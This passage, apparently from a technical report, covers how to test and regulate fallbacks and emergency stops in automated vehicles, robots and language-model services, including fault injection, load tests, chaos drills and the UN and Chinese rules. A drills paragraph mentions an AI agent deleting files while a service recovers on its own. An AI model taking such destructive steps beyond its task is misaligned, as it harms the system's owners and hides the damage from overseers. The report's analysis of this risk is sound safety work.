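The trajectory check started its fallback about 50 times per run, so a test that counted activations would have ranked it first. Yet it completed the fewest missions, although its four-point deficit could be due to chance. Like Simplex here, it reacts to the risk of collision, so it couldn't detect a skipped checkpoint. Even the best method failed in over a quarter of runs, and a completed mission doesn't prove that nobody was endangered on the way.

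In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that measures what happens after part of a robot fails. It can disable one or more joints at any point in a movement, and it records what the robot touches and with how much force. In one example, the shoulder joint shuts down and the arm falls onto a table. Such a test can show that cutting the power, a common emergency stop, is dangerous when a robot is holding something heavy. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a legged robot may fall over if it freezes in the middle of a step. But measuring contact force misses some harms, such as burns from hot soup, one of the loads that Nguyen and colleagues mention.

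The test should also continue after the machine has stopped, because it may start moving again. Kröger and Brettin traced what could happen to a car after its minimal risk manoeuvre, and many of their sequences end with the car driving again for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

### Searching for the worst scenarios

A simulator can run far more scenarios than a person can write, but most random ones are harmless. An automated search directs the runs towards danger:

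1. Engineers describe a scenario by numbers, such as the speed, the gap behind the car, the amount of rain and the moment when a sensor fails.
2. The simulator runs a batch of scenarios and scores how close each came to harm.
3. The program varies the worst ones and runs them again.
4. Engineers examine the failures and group those with the same cause.

To test a fallback, the search score must reflect both whether the trigger fired and whether the outcome was bad. A search for collisions alone may mostly find crashes in normal driving, when the fallback wasn't triggered. A second search can look for cases where the trigger should have fired but didn't.

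Near misses are good starting points for finding failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a program that restarts the simulation just before a near miss and makes small changes, many of which lead to a failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive searches found rare failures in a commercial self-driving lorry system where random simulation had found none.

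Finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen on the road. Importance sampling can estimate this from a search that favours dangerous scenarios. If a scenario x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures in N runs

Suppose a combination of rain and sensor failure occurs in one of 10,000 uses. Engineers include it in half of their 1,000 test runs, and the fallback fails in 50 of those 500 runs and in no others. To correct for testing the combination more often than it occurs in use, they weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 uses. Random testing would take an average of 100,000 runs to find one such failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using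 State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes such direct estimation as often impractical for this reason.

The estimate is accurate only if p(x) is. If engineers treat rain and sensor failures as independent but water causes the failures, the true rate may be a hundred times higher than the estimate. A search also becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, a limit that practitioners raised in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests driving systems. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

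### When the cause disables the fallback too

Many tests inject one fault at a time. A fallback can pass all of them and still fail when the fault that triggers it and the failure of equipment it needs have the same cause. To test for this, engineers can inject each fault that starts the fallback while removing, one at a time, the resources listed in the "required resources" row of the condition table in the section on hazard analysis. With 20 such faults and 6 resources, there are 120 combinations, and running each 299 times takes 35,880 runs. A simulator can complete these in a reasonable time, but a team testing on a track would have to pick the few combinations most likely to have a common cause.

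*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) tested two faults at once in a vehicle system. A delayed engine-speed signal combined with a pedal sensor stuck at one value moved the system from safe to faulty behaviour. Test duration also matters. When only the pedal signal was delayed, the system tolerated the delay for the first 120 seconds, but engine speeds were unacceptable between 175 and 375 seconds, so a two-minute test would have missed the failure.

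Where possible, it is better to trigger the common cause of several failures than to simulate the failures it is expected to produce. If a tester switches off the main computer and a camera in software, the test covers only those two losses. Cutting their shared power supply also disables everything else on that circuit, perhaps including a brake controller that the wiring diagram shows on another circuit. Similarly, disconnecting a whole data centre may reveal that the backup model depends on a login service there. Such tests can damage equipment, so engineers usually run them first on a bench or a spare copy of the system.

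### When everyone falls back at once

A load test checks whether a fallback still works when the whole fleet or user base needs it. Testers bring the system to its normal busy load, make the main system fail for everyone at the same moment, and measure how many cars or users are waiting, where, and for how long. They then remove the fault and keep measuring until the queue is gone.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested what happens to a conversation when one language model fails and another takes over. Each of their 150 conversations began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, and ended with a question about it. The main model failed just before answering. The researchers ran the set five times, with 100 conversations running at once. The backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the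 last message. The second result was certain in advance because the last message did not contain the fact. Both researchers work for a company that runs a service that switches between models in this way.

The problems that came up while preparing the test are more informative. An early version preserved nearly all the facts with 5 conversations at once, but only about 28 per cent with 100. The program had stored all the conversations in one place, so the backup received parts of other people's conversations. The fault was in the test software, but a real service that stores conversations in the same way could reveal one customer's messages to another.

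Pandey and Singh also tried a backup that accepted only 15 requests a minute. All 100 conversations switched to it at once, and those it rejected retried every two seconds. This could produce up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit, and the test system eventually crashed. They recommend longer waits with some randomness, so that the retries spread out. This prevents the surge in requests but doesn't add capacity, and at 15 requests a minute, answering 100 conversations still takes almost seven minutes. Their final results come from tests with a different backup.

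The last step of a load test is measuring the recovery, and testers can easily stop too soon. AWS reported that during an outage in October 2025, errors in one of its databases ended at 2:40 a.m., but customers could not start new servers in the region until after 10:36 a.m. A test that ended when the database recovered would have missed nearly eight hours of problems. A company whose fallback was to start replacement servers in that region would have had no fallback for most of the night.

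A robotaxi company can't stop 1,000 real cars for a test, but it can send simulated requests to its real operators. It can also scale the test down if it keeps the same ratio of cars to operators. In the earlier queue example, 1,000 cars with 70 operators waited 9.3 minutes for an answer, and 100 cars with 7 operators would wait equally long. A test with 100 cars and all 70 operators would produce no queue, much like the smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout. The company would need a traffic simulation to test how stopped cars block one another in a street, because a scaled-down test can't reproduce that.

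Mathematical models can narrow down which load tests to run. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) aims to calculate, much faster than load testing, which queue sizes and retry rules allow an overload to outlast its cause. Engineers can then test the real system near the predicted limit, because the model may leave out the part of the system that fails first.

### Drills in the live system

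A copy of a system never has quite the same settings, data and staff as the original, so chaos engineering injects faults into the live system. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Engineers first write down what they expect, such as "users will notice nothing". They then choose a small part of the system, set a rule for stopping the test, inject the fault and compare the result with their prediction. If the prediction holds, they repeat the test on a larger part.

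Drills can reveal an expired password, an alarm that goes to someone who has left the company, or a hotline that nobody answers. A robotaxi company could ask a fire department to call the company's hotline without warning during a busy hour, or disconnect one car on a closed street and time how long a crew takes to move it. But a small drill doesn't test for overload, and staff are better prepared for a scheduled drill than they would be for a failure at 3 a.m.

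Drills for AI agents need to measure what the agent does as well as whether the service recovers. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) notes that the usual chaos tools check whether a system withstands a fault, but don't assess an agent that tries to repair it. If the service recovers by itself while the agent is deleting files, the drill looks like a success. The paper's framework scores the agent's response, but with only one fault at a time.

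Live drills can also do harm, as Knight Capital's weekend recovery exercise did. In a flight by Chambers and colleagues, a drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the test pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

Testing in stages limits such harm. A team can start with bench tests, move to a closed track, and then use a few cars on quiet streets with a driver on board, advancing only when a stage meets a standard set beforehand. In shadow operation, the fallback runs without controlling the car, and engineers compare what it would have done with what happened. This is a safe way to count needless triggers, but it can't show how other drivers would react to a stop, because the fallback never stops the car. A company can also send copies of requests to a backup model and discard the answers, but it has to disable the backup's tools, or a copied payment request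 may cause a second payment.

### Whether the simulator can be trusted

Simulators are usually built and checked for normal operation, so they may be least accurate for a skid, a damaged wheel or a half-broken sensor. In the drone study, 11,160 simulated flights, which took 248 hours, still led the researchers to eight real faults. The developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of their own simulations and hundreds of real flights. Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real drone, and four occurred again. The other two involved the geofence (a virtual boundary that starts a fallback when the drone crosses it), which the simulator had modelled badly.

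The real flights repeated only scenarios that had failed in simulation, so they measured false alarms but couldn't reveal dangers the simulator had missed. To look for those dangers, a team also has to repeat a random sample of the passing scenarios on the track, including abnormal ones.

A fallback can pass simulated tests simply because the simulator uses the same equations as the fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* reports four sets of 1,000 simulated runs in which a vehicle strayed from its path until a backup controller took over. The vehicle never strayed more than a metre. It moved exactly as the switching rule assumed, so the runs confirm the rule's logic but don't show that a real vehicle would behave the same way.

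Track tests can supply measurements that the simulator lacks. Suppose the simulator assumes that a car with one failed brake circuit slows down at 6 m/s² and stops from 50 km/h in 16.1 metres. If the car takes 19 metres to stop on the track, its real deceleration is only about 5.1 m/s². The engineers then have to correct the simulator and rerun every scenario that depended on the old value. They should also measure how much the result varies, because one stop in dry conditions is little evidence of how the car will brake on worn tyres.

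### Monitoring for what nobody tested

Testers inject the faults they have thought of. Random combinations of faults and false perception outputs widen the range somewhat, but some conditions will appear only in service. A company can detect many of them by comparing every fallback activation with the range of conditions already analysed. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a proposed design for linked simulations of real systems, calls for a record of every failure, fallback, rollback and recovery, with the versions of the models and data in use. For a car, the record should also include the weather, the traffic, the other faults present, where the car stopped and how long it stayed there.

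If a fallback activates outside the analysed envelope, the company should investigate even if nobody was hurt. It doesn't need to wait for a statistically significant number of cases, because a single case proves that the condition occurs. Until it finishes the analysis, it can keep its cars out of that condition, for example by not driving them in heavy snow. One harmless outcome isn't enough reason to add the condition to the analysed envelope, since one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent at the usual confidence level.

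A company can use the same records to estimate roughly how often the fallback will be activated by a kind of condition nobody has seen before. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of activations. If a fleet has recorded 200 activations and six kinds of condition have each occurred once, about 3 per cent of further activations will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it no longer applies when the company expands to a new city or changes its software.

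Monitoring has two blind spots. First, it relies on what the system recorded, which can be wrong. The Cruise car mistakenly recorded a side collision, so an automatic check would have placed its pullover inside the analysed envelope. People therefore have to review some of the original camera and sensor recordings, including a sample from activations that seemed ordinary. Second, a missed trigger leaves no activation to review. To find missed triggers, a company has to search its records for near misses, customer complaints and sudden human interventions in which no fallback started.

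## What regulators require and what operators have shown

The newest rules for automated vehicles require a fallback and some analysis of its risks, but a company can carefully work out when its fallback is safe and never publish the result. Public documents therefore often show that a car must be able to stop by itself, but rarely how thoroughly anyone has analyzed the risks of stopping.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

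The UN vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the UN Regulation on driverless vehicles, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, though individual countries can still decline to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month after the article was published.

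The global text does not directly affect manufacturers, because each country must first decide what to adopt. In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with existing safety standards. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley predicts that the country will almost certainly not turn the text into law.

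Both texts require a fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some automated driving features rely on a person to take over on request, while others don't. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

The rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be at a standstill with its parking brake on. Examples of acceptable places include the traffic lane, the hard shoulder and the nearest parking space. A car that always stops in its lane could therefore meet the description, even if it were equipped to stop somewhere better. The guidance was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation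 document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version as due in September.

The drafters had also planned to explain how the fallback would differ between features with and without a person to take over. They dropped the explanation because they had not fully explored the differences and did not want to speculate, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They left the question for the next phase of their work.

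The change from "minimal" to "mitigated" risk, mentioned in the first section, doesn't make the stop any safer. A car that halts in a fast lane has reduced the risk of hitting something ahead, even if another car then hits it from behind. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the amendment changing the wording in the global text also sets a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². If this limits how hard the fallback may brake, it helps, but in the two-car example a follower that was slow to react still hit a car braking at that rate.

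### What a safety case has to prove

The UN rules address the analysis mainly through the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and a way to monitor its vehicles in service. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*).

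Amendments proposed in June would make this material cover fallback more explicitly. GlobalAutoRegs lists a requirement to describe how a feature responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions. Another would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits.

A good safety case would state the conditions under which the fallback has been analysed and give evidence for each, rather than just citing "the car stops" as the answer to every failure. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products that is meant to keep developers from omitting such details. It gives long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. An independent assessor then checks the case.

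Regulators have good reason to leave the choice of fallback to the manufacturer. A rule that every car must pull over after a collision would have required the movement that injured the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. But the UN rules contain no quantitative performance requirements, as Sidley points out, so they work only if the assessor can recognise a weak argument.

That assessor may work in another country, because the agreement behind the UN Regulation provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals. At a session in January 2026, the British representative told the Swiss representative, who had asked, that the competence requirements for approval authorities apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it from abroad (GlobalAutoRegs). A mistake by one authority could therefore put cars with an unsafe fallback on the roads of many countries.

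The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, but a car can also meet that standard with a dangerous fallback. Suppose human drivers injure someone ten times per million hours, and an automated car does so five times per million hours in normal driving. Its fallback runs once every 10,000 hours and injures someone in 2 per cent of activations, which adds two injuries per million hours. The car passes because its total of seven is still below ten. To detect the problem, the assessor has to compare the fallback with what a competent driver would do in a car with the same fault.

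### Which stops a company has to report

Monitoring in service could reveal such a fallback, provided the company reports the right events. The UN rules require a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE, which publishes the J3016 standard, submitted a paper on this requirement on 26 April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to SAE, the requirement did not cover cars that reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way to the stop. SAE also said the text did not define an unsafe place.

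Suppose a fleet uses its fallback 200 times in a year. Four cars fail to stop as they should, 30 stop in a live lane, and six force another driver to swerve while stopping. On SAE's reading, the company would report only the four failures under this item. The Wuhan stoppage might have produced no reports, since the cars did stop. Other reporting items may cover some of these events, especially those that end in a collision, and the drafters amended the fallback provisions again before the vote. But a regulator who counts only failed fallbacks can't tell how often successful ones cause harm.

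The recordings are also short. The June amendments to the global text require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, a recording centred on the first impact would have shown the start of the pullover but ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop, missing everything that happened while the car stood on the woman's leg.

The engineering standards have the same limit. Kröger and Brettin observe that the two safety standards manufacturers need to demonstrate the current state of technology cover driving only until the car stops. A company can follow both without examining how long the car can safely stay there or who will move it.

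The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles do cover the end of a fallback. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, set the condition described in the first section that the cause of the stop must be gone before the car drives on.

### China's mandatory standard

China regulates the end state more closely. Its standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, was approved on 30 July 2026, according to a notice from China's industry ministry. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over, and Level 4, where nobody does. The table compares it with the UN rules.

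| | UN rules | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the car may stop | Open; the draft guidance gives examples, including the traffic lane | At the roadside or, at Level 4, in another safe area; in its own lane if a severe failure makes that necessary |
| What the company has to show | An audited safety management system, a safety case and several kinds of test | Its ability to manage safety, a safety file and confirmatory tests |
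| Human benchmark | A competent driver | A competent and attentive driver |
| When it takes effect | End of January 2027 at the earliest for the UN Regulation; a national decision for the global text | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all types |

The stopping places and dates come from GlobalAutoRegs. At Level 3, the car must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and the driver can reactivate the automated system only after restarting the vehicle. The restart requirement prevents the system from resuming by itself a few seconds later, but the fault may remain after the restart.

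The order of stopping places would have mattered in Wuhan, where losing the connection may not by itself have prevented the cars from reaching the roadside. Under the new standard, their maker would have to explain why they did not go there. It could still answer that its software needed the connection to get them there, and a second requirement addresses that answer.

According to ifeng, the draft submitted for approval on 16 June required the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The ministry's announcement of the final standard mentions requirements for triggering and carrying out the minimal risk strategy, but it isn't that specific. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, so the clause probably survived in the same form.

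Testing also depends less on the manufacturer alone. According to the ministry's description, reproduced in ITHome's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026), the safety file is checked for completeness and robustness, and an outside laboratory then runs confirmatory tests on a track, on the road and in simulation. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* adds that the standard introduces a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform scenarios make results comparable, but developers can tune their cars to them, so a fallback may work well in the test and badly elsewhere.

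The organisations that drafted the standard included 18 vehicle manufacturers and Apollo, a subsidiary of Baidu, which runs the taxis that stopped in Wuhan. Apollo's involvement isn't unusual, and a company that has been through such a failure knows things the others don't, but it also has an interest in requirements that its existing cars can meet.

### A Chinese guide that asks for the analysis

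An older guide, issued by four Chinese ministries in 2023, describes the required analysis in more detail. It covers pilot projects in which automated vehicles drive on public roads with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Under the guide, the minimal risk strategy must take full account of safety risks within the limits of traffic law. The strategy's trigger, execution, ending and the information it gives people must all be reasonably designed.

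The company must identify hazards from malfunctions and rate each for severity, exposure and controllability, as in the hazard analysis of Safe Halt. It must also inject faults in its tests. Its safety requirements must account for how long the system can tolerate a fault and how long it can keep running in an emergency. The company must also look for harm that occurs when nothing is broken, and the specification for this work explicitly includes the minimal risk strategy. Its simulations must include dangerous and rare scenarios, and it must compare the results with track and road tests.

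A company that followed all this would have analysed much of its fallback. The guide also requires the company to describe the minimal risk strategy in the product manual, so users should at least know what the car will do. But describing the strategy is a much smaller duty than publishing evidence that it is safe.

The guide also covers rollback when a software update fails or stops partway. The vehicle must be able to return to an earlier usable version or make sure it is in a safe state. This requirement doesn't address an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. OpenAI had the equivalent problem with GPT-4o, when an update was deployed successfully but made the model behave badly.

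Companies have two hours after an accident to upload video of it. The video must run from at least 15 seconds before the event to at least five seconds after it, or until the automated system switches off, if that is sooner. The footage from before the event helps investigators understand why the trigger fired, but five seconds is too short to show what happens afterward. In the Cruise case, the recording could have ended while the car was still dragging the pedestrian.

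China may also change its road-traffic law. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* reports that the authorities proposed rules and responsibilities for automated vehicles and their manufacturers after the stoppage. Because it is a machine-generated summary of press coverage, it is weak evidence that the stoppage led to the proposal, and it doesn't show what the proposal would require of a fallback.

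### May a car ask for help first?

German law requires autonomous vehicles to have a fallback but leaves its trigger unclear. As Brettin and colleagues translate the law, a vehicle must be able to put itself automatically into "a state that minimizes risk" when it reaches a limit of its system, when a malfunction impairs its driving, and when it reaches the edge of its defined operating range.

These are also the moments when a car is likely to call a remote operator. Brettin and colleagues therefore find it unclear how a request for help fits the law. On a strict reading, the car must begin its minimal risk manoeuvre as soon as it reaches the limit, and can request advice only during the manoeuvre or after it has stopped. On a looser reading, a request for permission to cross a junction, for example, doesn't mean that the car has reached a limit.

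Under the strict reading, many cars would have stopped during the San Francisco blackout, but each would have looked for a suitable place instead of waiting at the junction for an answer. The looser reading avoids needless stops, but it lets the manufacturer decide what counts as a limit, so a car could wait indefinitely without triggering the fallback that the law requires. A time limit on waiting for an answer would be a compromise, though, as described earlier, the car may need help to reach the kerb.

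California requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, which makes operators responsible for having the staff that the fallback needs. A fire department can check compliance by telephone, though a call at a quiet time won't reveal much.

### Rules for AI in general

Outside transport, the rules are much less specific about fallbacks. The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems do not yet apply. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can, where appropriate, interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

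Article 14 assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it from wherever it is. For an agent halfway through moving a database, both assumptions may be false. Article 9 of the Act sets a general duty to identify and test for foreseeable risks, which could oblige a developer to check these assumptions, but only if somebody recognizes halting as a possible source of risk.

Most of the software fallbacks described earlier probably fall outside these articles. A coding agent or a general chatbot isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as selecting job applicants. Cars that need type approval are also largely exempt, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle rules.

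In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, but it addresses the question more directly. One of its actions, Measure 2.6, is for developers to demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework doesn't specify how many trials or what kind of evidence this demonstration needs. Another action, Manage 2.4, is to have working arrangements to override or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, with clear responsibility for using them. Knight Capital lacked such an arrangement when its order router went wrong.

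### What companies have made public

The fullest public analyses described in the earlier sections, those of Safe Halt and the F-16's ground collision system, do not come from companies that carry paying passengers.

Companies carry out such analyses. Waymo uses STPA and other methods, so somebody there has probably studied what happens when a car stops or calls for help, but a list of methods doesn't show what they found. Outsiders can't tell whether, before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's analysts missed the queue or identified it and judged it unlikely.

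Recall filings are more concrete, because a company has to explain what went wrong. The filings from Cruise and Zoox each describe one situation in which a car could move off dangerously, but each company identified that situation only after a collision. A recall filing doesn't have to list other unsafe situations, and Cruise's estimate of how often the problem could recur is based on simulations that the public can't examine.

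Waymo's account of the blackout gives figures on how its fallback performed in a real emergency, but not on how long the stops lasted or how often assistants answer no.

Developer documentation for language-model services, such as Anthropic's guide to its automatic fallback, covers some of the relevant conditions. Developers can use it to work out when the service will fail to switch to the backup, but they have to test whether the backup's answers are good enough for their task. OpenAI was unusually frank about the gaps in its testing in its account of the GPT-4o rollback.

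### Reasons for keeping the analysis private

A company has understandable reasons not to publish. A public list of triggers and untested conditions would help attackers. Test scenarios are expensive to develop, and competitors would get them for free. A list of known but unresolved hazards could be used against the company in court, and fear of that may discourage engineers from writing the list at all.

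In December 2025 the international association of vehicle manufacturers and the European association of parts suppliers also submitted a proposal to the UN drafters to clarify how the in-service reporting rules treat confidentiality, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Manufacturers may report near misses more openly if they know the authority won't share the reports.

For a safety filter, the security argument is the strongest of these, because text that works against one model can work against others. It is weaker for a robotaxi, because the activists in San Francisco discovered without any documents that a traffic cone on the bonnet stops the car. Security also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the number of long stops, which Waymo eventually published with no obvious harm to itself.

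Critics don't necessarily want to see everything. A company could confidentially give the authority the proof of earthquake readiness that Koopman wants. But the public then has to trust the authority, and in San Francisco, firefighters, dispatchers and bus drivers had to deal with the stopped cars. They need to know how many cars can call for help at once before responses slow down, and how long a stopped car may stay where it is.

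A summary could give them that without revealing the trigger. Suppose a company lists 20 conditions in which its cars might pull over. For 18 of them, it has met the standard from the previous section, with 299 trials of each and no failures. It has not finished testing the other two, snow and a damaged wheel, so it keeps its cars off the road when snow is forecast and has them stop in place after wheel damage. A city can learn from this summary which conditions the company has examined, while an attacker learns very little. The city can then ask an independent laboratory whether the trials were realistic.
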